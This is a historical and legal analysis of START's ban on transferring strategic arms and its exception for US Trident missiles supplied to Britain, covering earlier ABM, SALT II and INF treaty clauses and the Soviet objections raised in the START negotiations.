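# The ban on transferring strategic arms in START and its exception for British Trident

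## What START limited and why transfers to allies could undo it

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, or START I) was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It entered into force in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and expired in 2009. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), it brought the first significant cut in both countries' strategic nuclear weapons.

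START covered strategic offensive arms, meaning long-range ballistic missiles on land and in submarines, their launchers, and heavy bombers. Each side promised to reduce its own arms and not to transfer any to a third State (a country outside the treaty), except under a "pattern of cooperation" that already existed when the treaty was signed. In practice, the exception applied to Britain, which the United States had supplied with submarine missiles since the 1960s and intended to keep supplying. New START, the successor treaty, kept both the ban and the exception until it expired in February 2026.

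A treaty that capped AI computing power in two countries would have a similar problem if the chips could go to those countries' allies instead. How serious the problem was for START depends on what START counted.

### The ceilings and the counting rule

Article II of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in the U.S. State Department's copy, gave each side seven years from entry into force to reduce its deployed missiles and heavy bombers to no more than 1,600 in total. These could account for no more than 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles.

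In September 1990, the date both sides chose for their first data exchange, the United States had 8,210 warheads on ballistic missiles by the treaty's count and the Soviet Union had 9,416, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (1991). START required the United States to cut its total by 40% and the Soviet Union by 48%.

Warheads are hard to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone, where satellites cannot see them, and crews can add or remove them. START therefore attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Each Trident II, the newest American submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), counted as eight warheads, whether it carried five or a full load.

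Other rules kept the attributed warhead counts from falling too far below the real ones. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it, and each could inspect the other's deployed missiles to check. START also counted every deployed launch tube on a submarine as containing a missile, even when the crew had taken the missile out, beginning when the submarine first entered the water.

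The counting rules were much more lenient for bombers. The United States could equip a bomber for as many as 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, yet each of the first 150 such bombers counted as only ten warheads. A bomber that carried other nuclear weapons, such as gravity bombs, counted as one warhead. A side could therefore comply with the 6,000 ceiling while owning well over 6,000 warheads. The 4,900 ceiling, which excluded bombers, is a better measure for questions about submarine missiles.

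The treaty's main text leaves the figure of eight warheads per Trident II missile to a data annex, the Memorandum of Understanding, to which Article III refers. Most entries in that annex were each side's own claims, which the other could dispute, but both governments had agreed to the first set of attributed numbers, according to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. The September 1990 data show 96 deployed Trident II missiles and 768 warheads, and the U.S. State Department's *United States of America MOU Data* for January 2009 shows 336 missiles and 2,688 warheads, which is eight per missile in both years. The number for the older Trident I fell from eight to six over the same period, presumably under a provision that let each side lower the number for a few types. Legal rules set the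 number of warheads attributed to each missile, and the two governments could change it by agreed procedures.

### Three ways round a ceiling on two countries

Article I obliged each party to reduce "its" strategic offensive arms, so the limits covered only the two parties' weapons and excluded British, French and Chinese missiles. Without a ban on transfers, a weapon transferred to a third country would no longer have counted toward the limits, even though it still existed.

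Suppose the United States is exactly at the limit of 4,900 attributed warheads and wants 16 more Trident II missiles at sea. Putting them in an American submarine would add 128 attributed warheads and break the treaty. If it instead sold them to an ally whose submarine patrols the same ocean and threatens the same cities, the American total would stay at 4,900, but Moscow would still face 128 more warheads.

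Selling missiles to Britain changed who would give the order to fire them, but that did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union could ignore them. British governments took their control over firing very seriously. In July 1980 their defence ministry argued publicly that a British force could devastate the Soviet Union even if the United States held back, as the historian Burr (2021) recounts in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*. But American officials did not think of the force as wholly separate from their own plans. A review from the same year, which Burr also describes, listed as one advantage of the sale that the missiles would serve the target list of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is an American officer.

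A non-transfer clause closes this route by barring the parties from giving the limited weapons to anyone outside the treaty. START's version is the First Agreed Statement, a binding annex provision in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*. Such a clause is fairly easy to apply because it is clear whether a missile has changed hands. But it is narrow, and doesn't cover blueprints, components or technical advice unless the drafters mention them.

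A country can also escape the treaty's limits without transferring any weapons, by promising an ally something that the treaty forbids. If a defence pact obliged the United States to keep 2,000 missiles and bombers ready to protect an ally, Washington would have two incompatible obligations and could cite the pact as its reason for breaking the treaty's ceiling. Article XVI, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, addressed this by barring both sides from taking on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty.

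When a country bases its own weapons on an ally's soil instead of transferring them, they still count toward its treaty limits. They are harder to verify, however, because the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit sites outside the two parties' territory. Article V banned such basing, though submarines could still call at foreign ports and bombers could go abroad temporarily.

This was an active issue in 1991, and it also involved Britain. American missile submarines operated from Holy Loch in Scotland. The United States listed them in the treaty data under Charleston, South Carolina, and maintained that its activities at Holy Loch did not amount to "basing". Secretary of State James Baker nevertheless wrote to his Soviet counterpart on the day of signature that the activities at Holy Loch would end within five months of the treaty's entry into force. This assurance was unnecessary if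 the American reading was right, so the letter suggests that the Soviets took little comfort from that reading.

A non-circumvention clause is broader than a ban on specific acts. It commits the parties not to defeat the treaty's limits through other states or by other means, so it can cover blueprints and methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet. It also invites disputes, because the parties have to agree on what counts as defeating a limit. A superpower with close allies therefore has reason to prefer a list of specific banned acts that leaves out its existing cooperation with those allies.

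### How Britain came to have American missiles

In December 1962, at Nassau in the Bahamas, President John F. Kennedy agreed with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan to supply Britain with Polaris, America's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. The two governments signed a formal agreement on 6 April 1963. Article I of the *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), published by the FCDO, the British foreign ministry, requires the United States to provide and Britain to buy "Polaris missiles (less warheads), equipment, and supporting services". A letter of the same date in Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, repeats the Nassau terms that the missiles would be available "on a continuing basis" and that Britain would build the submarines to carry them.

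This cooperation continued for a very long time, but not always smoothly. In 1973 Britain asked about Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, with its full set of warheads that could each strike a separate target. The Nixon administration refused, partly because it feared trouble with Congress and in its arms talks with Moscow. Britain instead developed its own improvement to Polaris, called Chevaline, which put two warheads on each missile and first went on patrol in 1982.

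Prime Minister James Callaghan raised Trident I, a missile that could carry up to eight separately aimed warheads, with President Jimmy Carter in January 1979. Margaret Thatcher's government announced the deal on 15 July 1980. The Carter administration charged Britain $100 million towards research and development, though officials had earlier discussed $400 million. In return, Britain agreed to provide air defence for American bases on its territory and, in an understanding that neither government announced, to allow the Americans freer use of the island of Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

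Then the Reagan administration decided to replace Trident I with the larger Trident II. Thatcher did not want a missile that its maker was about to abandon, and in 1982 she switched too. The research charge this time was $116 million, about half of what American negotiators had first asked for. The governments used the agreement written for Polaris to cover its successors instead of signing a new sales treaty. The UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes* (1983) lists the deal as an acquisition "under the Polaris Sales Agreement", and the U.S. Navy still describes that agreement as a 1963 document amended in 1982.

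The division of labour has stayed roughly the same since the start. American industry makes the missiles, and Britain builds the submarines and the warheads. The warheads are not purely British, however. The two countries have exchanged weapons data under a 1958 agreement, Britain tested devices in Nevada, and in 1980 Carter's staff were worrying about whether they could promise plutonium for the new British warheads. The warheads' nationality did not affect how START counted them, because the treaty attributed warheads to the missile.

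The United States stores all of Britain's non-deployed Trident II missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia, and prepares them for issue to British submarines, according to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. It also lets Britain use American support and test facilities. The two navies therefore share a single pool of missiles. The arrangement is so close that good sources disagree about whether Britain owns its missiles. The American commentary describes a sale, while Burr calls the missiles leased. The word "purchase" in the 1963 agreement favours a sale.

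A single missile from the pool shared by the United States and Britain illustrates the gap in START. The treaty's ceilings applied to deployed missiles, and it set no overall cap on spare ones for submarines. A Trident II stored at Kings Bay therefore added nothing to the count under the 4,900-warhead limit. It added eight warheads if loaded onto an American submarine and none if loaded onto a British one.

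When Bush and Gorbachev signed START, the United States had promised Trident missiles to Britain but had not yet transferred most of them. Work on HMS Vanguard, the first British submarine built to carry them, had begun in 1986, but it did not go on patrol until 1994.

### How big the gap was

Britain planned four Vanguard-class submarines, each with 16 launch tubes. At START's rate of eight warheads a missile, the sum is:

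4 submarines × 16 missiles × 8 attributed warheads = 512 warheads

That is about 10% of the 4,900 ceiling. The 64 missiles would have been 4% of the 1,600 missiles and bombers that each superpower could keep. The United States had to remove 3,310 warheads from its ballistic missiles, so a British force at full strength would have offset about 15% of the American reduction.

The figure of 512 is the most warheads START would have counted for this force. It assumes that every tube holds a missile, as START did for American submarines. The treaty counted deployed missiles by their launchers, so the number of missiles Britain bought does not change this maximum. But Britain could reach 512 only with enough missiles and warheads, and the real force has had far fewer warheads. Burr, writing in 2021, gives a load of eight missiles and 40 warheads for each submarine, but notes that more would be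 possible.

| Measure of the British force | Warheads | Share of the 4,900 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 full tubes at START's attributed number | 512 | 10.4% |
| Stockpile ceiling that Britain announced in March 2021 | 260 | 5.3% |
| Estimated stockpile, 2021 | 225 | 4.6% |
| Four submarines with 40 warheads each | 160 | 3.3% |

The last three rows give only a rough idea of scale, because they date from twelve years after START expired and the British government keeps the detailed numbers secret. Still, the whole stockpile, including warheads that were not at sea, would have filled less than half of the 512. A gap of 3% or even 10% would not have overturned the balance between two countries with 4,900 missile warheads each, which helps explain why Moscow could accept an exception for Britain.

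Having no ban at all would have been harder to accept. The maximum of 512 holds only for four submarines and one ally. Without a ban, the United States could have sold Britain missiles for a fifth submarine or sold them to another ally, limited only by what American factories could make and what allies could afford.

As the superpowers disarmed, the British force covered by the exception would also grow relative to theirs. The American review of 1980 had put the planned British Trident force at 7% of total Soviet strategic forces, the same share as Polaris in 1970. By START's figures, 512 British warheads equalled about 5% of Soviet missile warheads in 1990 and about 10% of the number the Soviet Union could keep. The proportion would nearly double without Britain adding any warheads, and any later treaty with lower ceilings would raise it again.

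## Earlier clauses in the ABM, SALT II and INF treaties, 1972 to 1987

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for about twenty years over how a treaty should prevent either side from using allies to get around its limits. Their earlier agreements used three kinds of clause: a ban on transferring the limited weapons, a general ban on circumvention, and a ban on taking on conflicting obligations.

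| Agreement | Bans transfers by name | Bans circumvention in general | Bans conflicting obligations | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972), on missile defences | Yes | No | Yes | 1972 |
| Interim Agreement (1972), on offensive missiles | No | No | No | 1972 |
| SALT II (1979), on offensive arms | No | Yes | Yes | Never |
| INF Treaty (1987), on medium-range ground-launched missiles | No | No | Yes | 1988 |

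The United States accepted a ban on transferring missile defences, which it was not supplying to anyone, but resisted a ban on transferring offensive missiles, which it was supplying to Britain.

### The ban on transferring missile defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. The National Security Archive explains that such defences threatened to speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles and warheads in response to the other's interceptors. The 1972 ABM Treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each.

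Article IX of the ABM Treaty (1972) barred both sides from transferring ABM systems or their components to other states and from deploying them outside their own territory. Article X barred them from taking on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty. The components were interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guide them, so it was usually clear whether an object fell under the ban.

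In an agreed statement that they initialled on the day of signature, the two delegations extended the ban in Article IX to technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building the limited systems. Because of the word "specially", the ban covered a drawing of an interceptor but not a textbook on radar, even if an ally's engineers found the textbook useful.

The ban did little harm to the United States and its allies. Britain even gained from the treaty as a whole, because its small missile force would face only the defences around Moscow, not a nationwide system.

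On the same day, 26 May 1972, the two governments signed the Interim Agreement, which froze their numbers of offensive missile launchers for five years. None of its eight articles mentions transfers or conflicting obligations. The omission was deliberate. In April 1972 the American delegation had formally stated that Article IX of the ABM Treaty set no precedent for offensive arms, because transferring those was more complex and might need a different solution. British submarines had been carrying American Polaris missiles since 1968, and a similar clause on offensive arms would have put that supply in doubt.

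The ban on blueprints was tested most in the 1980s, when the United States invited allies to join the Strategic Defense Initiative. President Ronald Reagan had announced this research programme on defences against ballistic missiles in 1983. Britain signed an agreement on its participation in December 1985. The US government maintained that the allied work would comply with the treaty.

Article IX of the ABM Treaty restricted transfers to other states but not purchases from them. A British firm could therefore design a better sensor and sell it to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would break the treaty if it sent the firm construction drawings for an interceptor. Most research fell between these cases. A study of laser optics, for example, might contribute to a missile defence ten years later without describing any component that existed yet.

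New technology made the question even harder. Article II of the ABM Treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. That left room to argue about whether a laser weapon was a component, and the Reagan administration read the treaty's restrictions narrowly. So even the most explicit of these clauses worked well only for finished equipment and detailed plans.

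### What the Soviet Union proposed for offensive arms

SALT II, the next round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was meant to replace the Interim Agreement with a longer-lasting one. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains the negotiators' working draft of 13 November 1975, with brackets around each passage that only one side supported. Three consecutive articles in the draft dealt with other countries.

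Article XIII, a Soviet proposal, would have barred actions that could lead to the agreement being "weakened or circumvented" through third states or in any other way. Article XIV, also a Soviet proposal, would have banned transferring strategic offensive arms or helping to develop them, in particular through "components, technical descriptions or blueprints". Article XV, on conflicting obligations, had no brackets because both sides already accepted it.

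The Soviet Article XIV was much stricter than the ABM ban, from which it apparently borrowed. It left out the qualification about plans "specially worked out" for construction, and it covered assistance in general. At the time, the United States was helping Britain with Chevaline, the British improvement to Polaris. According to Burr, Britain asked for underground tests in Nevada and flight tests on American ranges, and wanted the American company Lockheed to help fit the new front end to the missile. The Soviet text could have stopped all of this, and might also have stopped the supply of spare parts for missiles Britain already had.

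Soviet negotiators also tried in other ways to include allied forces in the negotiations. Their chief, Vladimir Semenov, asked the United States to state that it would reduce the nuclear systems it had based within range of Soviet territory. He also said the Soviet side would raise the issue of nuclear weapons in third countries at the next round of talks. The American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, refused to put either subject on the agenda.

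The American paper attached to the draft proposed a simpler agreement that would postpone the hardest questions. It recommended deleting Articles XIII and XIV but left Article XV, on conflicting obligations, in place. Article XV posed little danger to the British supply arrangement, because a promise to sell missiles to Britain would conflict with the treaty only if the treaty forbade such sales. Without Article XIV, the treaty would not have expressly forbidden them.

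The United States had rejected a transfer ban before this draft, by 1973, as Burr shows from advice that James Schlesinger, soon to become defence secretary, gave to Henry Kissinger. Schlesinger regarded the rejection as a reason against selling Britain missiles with separately aimed warheads, because the administration would have had trouble defending such a sale while telling the Soviets that no ban was needed. The State Department had also warned that selling Poseidon could cause problems over transfers in the talks. The United States had kept its legal freedom to sell, but selling during the negotiations carried political risks.

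### Cruise missiles and the American fallback

By 1977, when Jimmy Carter became president, the dispute had shifted mainly from Britain's submarines to the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and flies low under enemy radar. European governments had become interested in cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted limits on these too, and in the 1975 draft it had proposed banning sea-based ones with ranges above 600 kilometres. If SALT II both limited cruise missiles and banned transfers, the allies could lose access to the technology without having taken part in the talks.

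American officials were slow to explain their position to the allies. At a White House meeting in June 1977, whose record the CIA has released, Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, asked how well the allies understood it, and the discussion suggested that they did not. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said he did not want to encourage the allies to acquire cruise missiles, but he also did not want to appear to be withholding the technology. The American refusal therefore looks less like simple generosity towards allies and more like a wish to decide which technology to share, which a treaty ban would have prevented.

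That autumn the administration prepared a compromise. Brzezinski instructed the delegation to maintain its position on both non-circumvention and non-transfer for the time being. Later the chairman could sound out the Soviets informally about a fallback formula on circumvention, but only after the United States had discussed it with Britain, France and West Germany. The historian Ralph Dietl argues more generally, in *Beyond Parity*, that NATO allies began to shape American arms control policy under Carter. The instruction to consult these three allies before the Soviets fits his argument.

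The public learned of the allied worries in early December 1977, around a meeting of NATO ministers. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* describes the possible loss of American cruise missile technology as the allies' major concern then. Senators had questioned the negotiators a few weeks earlier, but the transcript published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) is of limited help because the executive branch removed details of the negotiating positions. The committee's chairman, John Sparkman, complained that the first version he received would add little, if anything, to public understanding of the talks.

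In the surviving part of his remarks, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the senators that any agreement had to leave the United States and its allies at least as strong relative to the Soviet Union as they would be without one. A ban on transfers would have been hard to reconcile with that standard, because it would have deprived the allies of weapons or technology they might otherwise have had. The Soviet Union had no comparable supply arrangement to give up in return.

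By September 1978 the issue had become less contentious. Paul Warnke, the head of the American arms control agency, had just met Soviet officials in Moscow. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he pointed out to Carter that none of them had mentioned the American position on non-circumvention. They may have accepted it, or they may have been busy with other matters, since the same talks covered new missile types and the range of a Soviet bomber.

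### What SALT II said and what Washington told NATO

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Under Article XII, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Article XIII repeated the promise negotiators had agreed by 1975 about conflicting obligations.

Much of Article XII came from the Soviet draft. The final text kept the reference to other states and the catch-all ending, but it dropped the separate ban on transfers and no longer covered actions that merely "could lead to" the treaty being weakened. Moscow got a clause that explicitly covered circumvention through allies, and Washington avoided any list of things it could not supply.

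Neither side got a definition of "circumvent." *1979 SALT II* (1979) prints the treaty's many agreed statements and common understandings beneath the articles they explain. Some address subjects as technical as what counts as a launcher, but none explains this word. A reader has to decide whether it covers every transfer that adds to the forces facing the other side, or only a transfer made to escape a limit.

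The United States explained how it interpreted Article XII of SALT II in a statement to its NATO allies on 29 June 1979, eleven days after the treaty was signed. It told them that the article added nothing to the specific obligations in the rest of the treaty. It also said that existing patterns of collaboration and cooperation with allies would continue, and that the article would not prevent cooperation on modernising allied forces.

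In the statement, the United States accepted one restriction, that it could not get round the treaty by transferring to an ally weapons that the treaty prohibited to the United States itself. For example, SALT II banned ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on surface ships, so on this reading the United States could not have supplied such a system to an ally. The clause did not necessarily rule out transfers of weapons that the treaty limited in number but still permitted, and Washington would consider these case by case, as it had before.

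Trident fell into this permitted category because the treaty allowed submarine-launched missiles with several warheads, up to a ceiling. On the American reading, Article XII therefore left selling them to Britain as a matter of policy.

START's later exception for "patterns of cooperation" closely resembles the wording of this statement, which is its most likely origin. But the phrase had a very different legal weight in 1979, when it was part of an American interpretation given for the benefit of allies. The Soviet Union knew of this interpretation but had not promised to accept it.

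A few weeks after Margaret Thatcher's government took office in May 1979, Vance assured her defence secretary, Francis Pym, that SALT would not limit any commitments on technology transfer, according to Burr. Vance also told Pym to continue planning for a successor to Polaris.

### Article XII and the Trident sale

In July 1980 the United States agreed to sell Trident I missiles to Britain. Suppose SALT II had been in force and the Soviet Union had objected.

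Moscow could reasonably have argued from SALT II's wording alone that the sale of Trident to Britain got round the treaty's limits through another state. The treaty initially limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with separately aimed warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Four British submarines with 16 tubes each would add 64 launchers for missiles with separately aimed warheads, equal to 2.7% of the overall ceiling and 4.8% of the smaller one. Britain would also be getting a more capable weapon than it had before, so Moscow could have denied that the sale merely continued an old arrangement.

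The United States could have answered that the treaty limited only American and Soviet launchers, and that Britain was not a party. Britain already had four Polaris submarines with 16 tubes each, so replacing them would leave its number of launchers the same. The negotiating history also favoured the United States. The Soviet Union had proposed an explicit ban on transfers, the United States had refused it, and the two sides had signed a treaty without one. If the general wording of Article XII banned all transfers anyway, the Soviet Union would have gained the ban that the United States had refused.

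I find the American case stronger for a replacement force of similar size.

The argument that only American launchers mattered gets weaker as the number supplied grows. Few people would have accepted it if the United States had supplied 640 launchers instead of 64. Article XII does not specify how many launchers can be sold before a permitted sale becomes circumvention.

Complaints would have gone to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two governments had set up in 1972. Each government appointed one commissioner, and the commission met in private. It could discuss a dispute, but no one had the authority to settle it if the two governments could not agree.

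Article XII of SALT II contains no exception for countries that had already received missile technology. Burr writes that the treaty did not exclude further transfers to them, which is a fair description of how Washington understood it. But the Carter administration did not treat the wording as settling the matter. In October 1979 it asked Britain to delay its formal request for Trident, partly because it feared that the Soviets would use the sale as an excuse to wreck SALT II. A British official replied that the two governments could "stage manage" the decision. The more urgent reason for the delay was a NATO decision on new missiles in Europe, but when Carter met Thatcher that December, American agreement to the sale still depended on ratification of SALT II.

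SALT II was never ratified. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). International law still required each signatory to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until that signatory made clear that it would not join. Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. But Article XII never took effect as a treaty obligation, so the Trident sale never formally tested its meaning.

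### The INF Treaty and West Germany's missiles

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XIV obliged them to comply with the treaty and not to assume "any international obligations or undertakings" that would conflict with it. The treaty had no separate ban on transfers and no general ban on circumvention.

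The INF Treaty needed explicit limits on transfers less than a treaty with ceilings would. Under SALT II the United States could legally go on making submarine missiles, so it would always have had some to sell. The INF Treaty banned the production and possession of the missiles it covered. Those missiles still existed during the three years allowed for destruction, but each side had declared its stocks and had to destroy them, so giving any to an ally would have broken that duty. However, Article XIV did not expressly forbid the United States to give technical advice to an ally that wanted to build such missiles itself.

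The difficult case was West Germany's 72 Pershing Ia missiles, whose range fell within the treaty's limits and whose nuclear warheads remained in American custody. In 1987 the Soviet Union insisted that these weapons be eliminated too. The United States replied that the negotiations were about American and Soviet missiles, and that it would not bargain over an ally's weapons or its existing cooperation with that ally.

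This was the same principle that Washington had put to NATO in 1979, though Americans usually called such an arrangement a "program of cooperation". Article XIV contains neither START's phrase about patterns nor an exception for cooperation with allies. The Pershing dispute is therefore better evidence of a consistent American policy than of the origin of START's wording.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl ended the deadlock on 26 August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would dismantle its Pershing Ia missiles once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. The missiles stayed outside the treaty, as the United States had wanted, but the Soviet Union still secured their removal. Moscow could not expect the same solution for Trident, because Britain had no intention of giving up its only long-range nuclear missiles.

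## Soviet objections to British Trident in the START talks, 1982 to 1991

The START talks opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, the year Britain switched its order to Trident II, and lasted nine years. At the last session Linton Brooks, who by then led the American delegation, said that the first draft had been 59 pages long and the finished treaty was more than 600. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published his speech in a declassified record, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991).

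Soviet negotiators had several objections to British Trident. American missiles in British submarines would add warheads outside the treaty's ceilings. Britain might test Trident II with more warheads than START attributed to it. American test ranges and the Kings Bay depot would serve a force that the treaty did not limit, and American support for modernising that force was open-ended.

The official American commentary on the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the American replies at length but the Soviet questions only briefly. Parts of the Soviet case therefore have to be inferred from American negotiators' denials.

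### British warheads stay outside the ceilings

Reagan and Gorbachev announced the ceiling of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads after their Washington summit in December 1987. In January 1988 Paul Flynn, a member of the British parliament, asked the defence ministry whether the ceiling would restrict Trident. Ian Stewart, a defence minister, replied that only the American and Soviet governments were party to the talks, so the ceiling applied only to their missiles and had no implications for modernising the British force (Hansard, 1988).

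That June Lord Kennet pointed out a possible weakness in this position. The text that the superpowers had just agreed in Moscow appeared to cover every strategic system that either might "deploy or produce". American factories would produce Britain's Trident missiles, so a treaty on those lines could have covered them before they reached a British submarine. Kennet asked whether Britain would negotiate to keep them out.

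Lord Trefgarne, who answered for the government, did not address the point about production. He said that the talks dealt with American and Soviet systems, and that the Soviet Union "has accepted that the UK deterrent is not included" (Hansard 1988). As a British minister, he had an interest in calling the Soviet position settled, but a later Soviet statement supports his account. In May 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told James Baker that he had no argument with him about Trident II.

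Leaving British forces out of the count left open what help the United States could give them, and by the last years of the talks Soviet negotiators were arguing mainly about that help.

### Inspections and the shared missile pool

Kennet also asked about verification that day (Hansard, 1988). The superpowers planned to exchange data on where they made, assembled and repaired missiles, to inspect those places, and to monitor the gates of critical factories continuously. Kennet asked whether these measures would affect Britain's missiles, which would come from the same production line as American ones.

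Another MP, Roland Boyes, asked in December how verification under the treaty would cover the missiles from the shared pool that the Royal Navy held. According to Hansard (1988), the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave repeated that the talks covered only American and Soviet weapons. He added that the superpowers had not yet agreed the details of verification and that Britain kept in regular contact with both.

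On the point that mattered most to Britain, Washington had already decided that Soviet inspectors would never board a British submarine, even if it carried Trident or was using an American base. *START Negotiations and Trident* (1988), a U.S. Department of State fact sheet from November 1988, describes this rule and the rest of the new U.S. position on inspections. Each side could demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site on an agreed list, and the other could not refuse. Each could also ask to inspect unlisted sites, but the other could refuse. All Soviet inspections would take place on American territory.

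This would have meant that Soviet inspectors at Kings Bay could examine an American submarine but not a British one at the next pier, even though it loaded missiles from the same depot.

The Soviet delegation wanted inspections to cover strategic arms in third countries. At a meeting in Moscow on 17 May 1990, its head, Yuri Nazarkin, said he had instructions to raise the subject of these arms, though he had nothing new to offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* (1990), his position was that each side should keep its strategic arms on its own territory once the reductions were complete. Until then, each should have the right to observe the reductions wherever the arms were, and Nazarkin thought Washington could arrange this with the host countries.

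American submarines were using a British base at Holy Loch in Scotland, and British submarines would soon be using an American base. The United States opposed Soviet inspections of either base.

### The formal statement of December 1989

On 9 December 1989 the American delegation handed over a formal statement about Britain, which the official commentary summarises. The United States stressed that Britain had a legal and sovereign right to an independent nuclear force. It said it would sell Britain Trident II and support the missile afterwards, including through its test ranges and the Kings Bay depot.

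In 1979 the United States had explained its reading of SALT II to its NATO allies. Ten years later, more than eighteen months before the two presidents signed START, it told the Soviet delegation directly about its plans for Britain. The Soviet Union therefore could not later claim to have signed without knowing about the sale, the test ranges or the depot. But the statement also gave Soviet negotiators a new concern, because it described a "broad pattern of close cooperation" in which the Trident II sale was only one item.

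American negotiators also said that British tests and deployments would not circumvent any provision of START. They added that American help with those tests, including the use of ranges and maintenance facilities, was consistent with British sovereignty and American obligations.

Sovereignty is a good reason why Britain could test its missiles as it liked, but a weaker reason why the United States could help. START restricted American conduct in many ways, and the Soviet Union was entitled to ask whether it should also restrict American help with an ally's tests.

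### Why a British test flight could matter

START barred each side from testing or deploying Trident II with more than the eight warheads attributed to it. The ban on testing matters because a navy that has never flown the missile with twelve warheads cannot be confident that a secret load of twelve would work. A platform at the top of the missile has to release the warheads one after another, each towards its own target, and extra warheads change the sequence of releases and shorten the missile's range.

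The rule was strict enough that the Soviet Union needed an exception for one of its own missiles, the ageing SS-11. START counted each SS-11 as carrying one warhead, although some carried three that could not be aimed separately.

START barred the United States from testing a Trident II with twelve warheads, but the ban did not apply to Britain. If a British submarine had fired a missile from the shared pool with that load, American radars would probably have tracked it, and American engineers could have learned how it behaved with the extra weight. The United States would have gained much of the benefit of a test it could not carry out itself.

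The possible effect on the count was large. In January 2009 the United States had 336 deployed Trident II missiles. If each had carried twelve warheads and counted as eight, the sum would be:

336 missiles × (12 − 8) warheads = 1,344 uncounted warheads

That is more than twice the 512 warheads that START would have attributed to Britain's entire Trident force. By this calculation, British missile tests could have undermined the warhead ceiling more than the British force itself. But this is a worst case, because the United States would have needed 1,344 spare warheads and would have had to load them secretly while the other side's inspectors had the right to check its deployed missiles.

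Twelve warheads per missile was a realistic number. In 1987 American officials disagreed over whether to test Trident II with more than eight. The Navy and the State Department were against it, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger won White House approval for a September flight with nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks*, published that October. The Navy feared that a treaty would then count every Trident II as carrying twelve. An allowance of 2,400 warheads would cover 300 missiles at eight warheads each, but only 200 at twelve, so the Navy could have lost up to a third of the submarines it wanted.

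If British tests could raise the number of warheads attributed to each Trident II missile, a British decision could force the United States to shrink its submarine force. If they could not, the Soviet Union had to accept that a British test might show the missile could carry more warheads than the treaty counted.

The Americans insisted to the Soviet side that Britain could test and deploy Trident II with any number of warheads without changing the number attributed to American missiles. This fitted the way the American and Soviet governments were setting those numbers. A Reagan administration directive in the Reagan Library ties the numbers for existing missile types to the joint statement of December 1987 and leaves those for new types to negotiation.

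### What the Americans promised in July 1990

On 11 July 1990 Richard Burt, who led the American delegation before Brooks, gave a further assurance that the United States would treat any long-range ballistic missile launched from a test range, or from anywhere else on American soil, as an American missile. Every such launch would comply with the treaty, including its warhead limits. But he said that launches of British missiles from British submarines were a matter for Britain alone, and that the treaty did not regulate American support for them, such as radio and radar tracking. Nazarkin replied that the Soviet Union was satisfied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary.

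Burt used the term "test range" broadly, for any facility that supports tests, including the Eastern Test Range at Cape Canaveral in Florida. START defined it more narrowly, as an area of land from which strategic missiles are launched, which excluded the Eastern Test Range. Because Burt mentioned American soil, the narrower definition could not weaken his promise.

The assurance barred Britain and the United States from launching a Trident II with twelve warheads from a pad in Florida and calling it a British test, but Britain could still fire the same missile from a submarine off the Florida coast while American radars tracked it. START required the United States and the Soviet Union to share the data that their own missiles transmitted in flight, but it gave the Soviets no right to data from British launches.

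So Burt had dealt with only the less troublesome part of the objection. Nazarkin may have thought that a British test with a heavier load was unlikely, or that inspections of American missiles were protection enough. He and Burt also still disagreed on a larger issue, how far American help to Britain could go.

### "All kinds of strategic arms"

At the meeting of 17 May 1990, Burt acknowledged that it was the Americans' turn to respond on non-circumvention. Two days later, as his visit to Moscow was ending, Baker discussed two drafts with Shevardnadze, a treaty article on non-circumvention and an American statement about Trident II and Britain.

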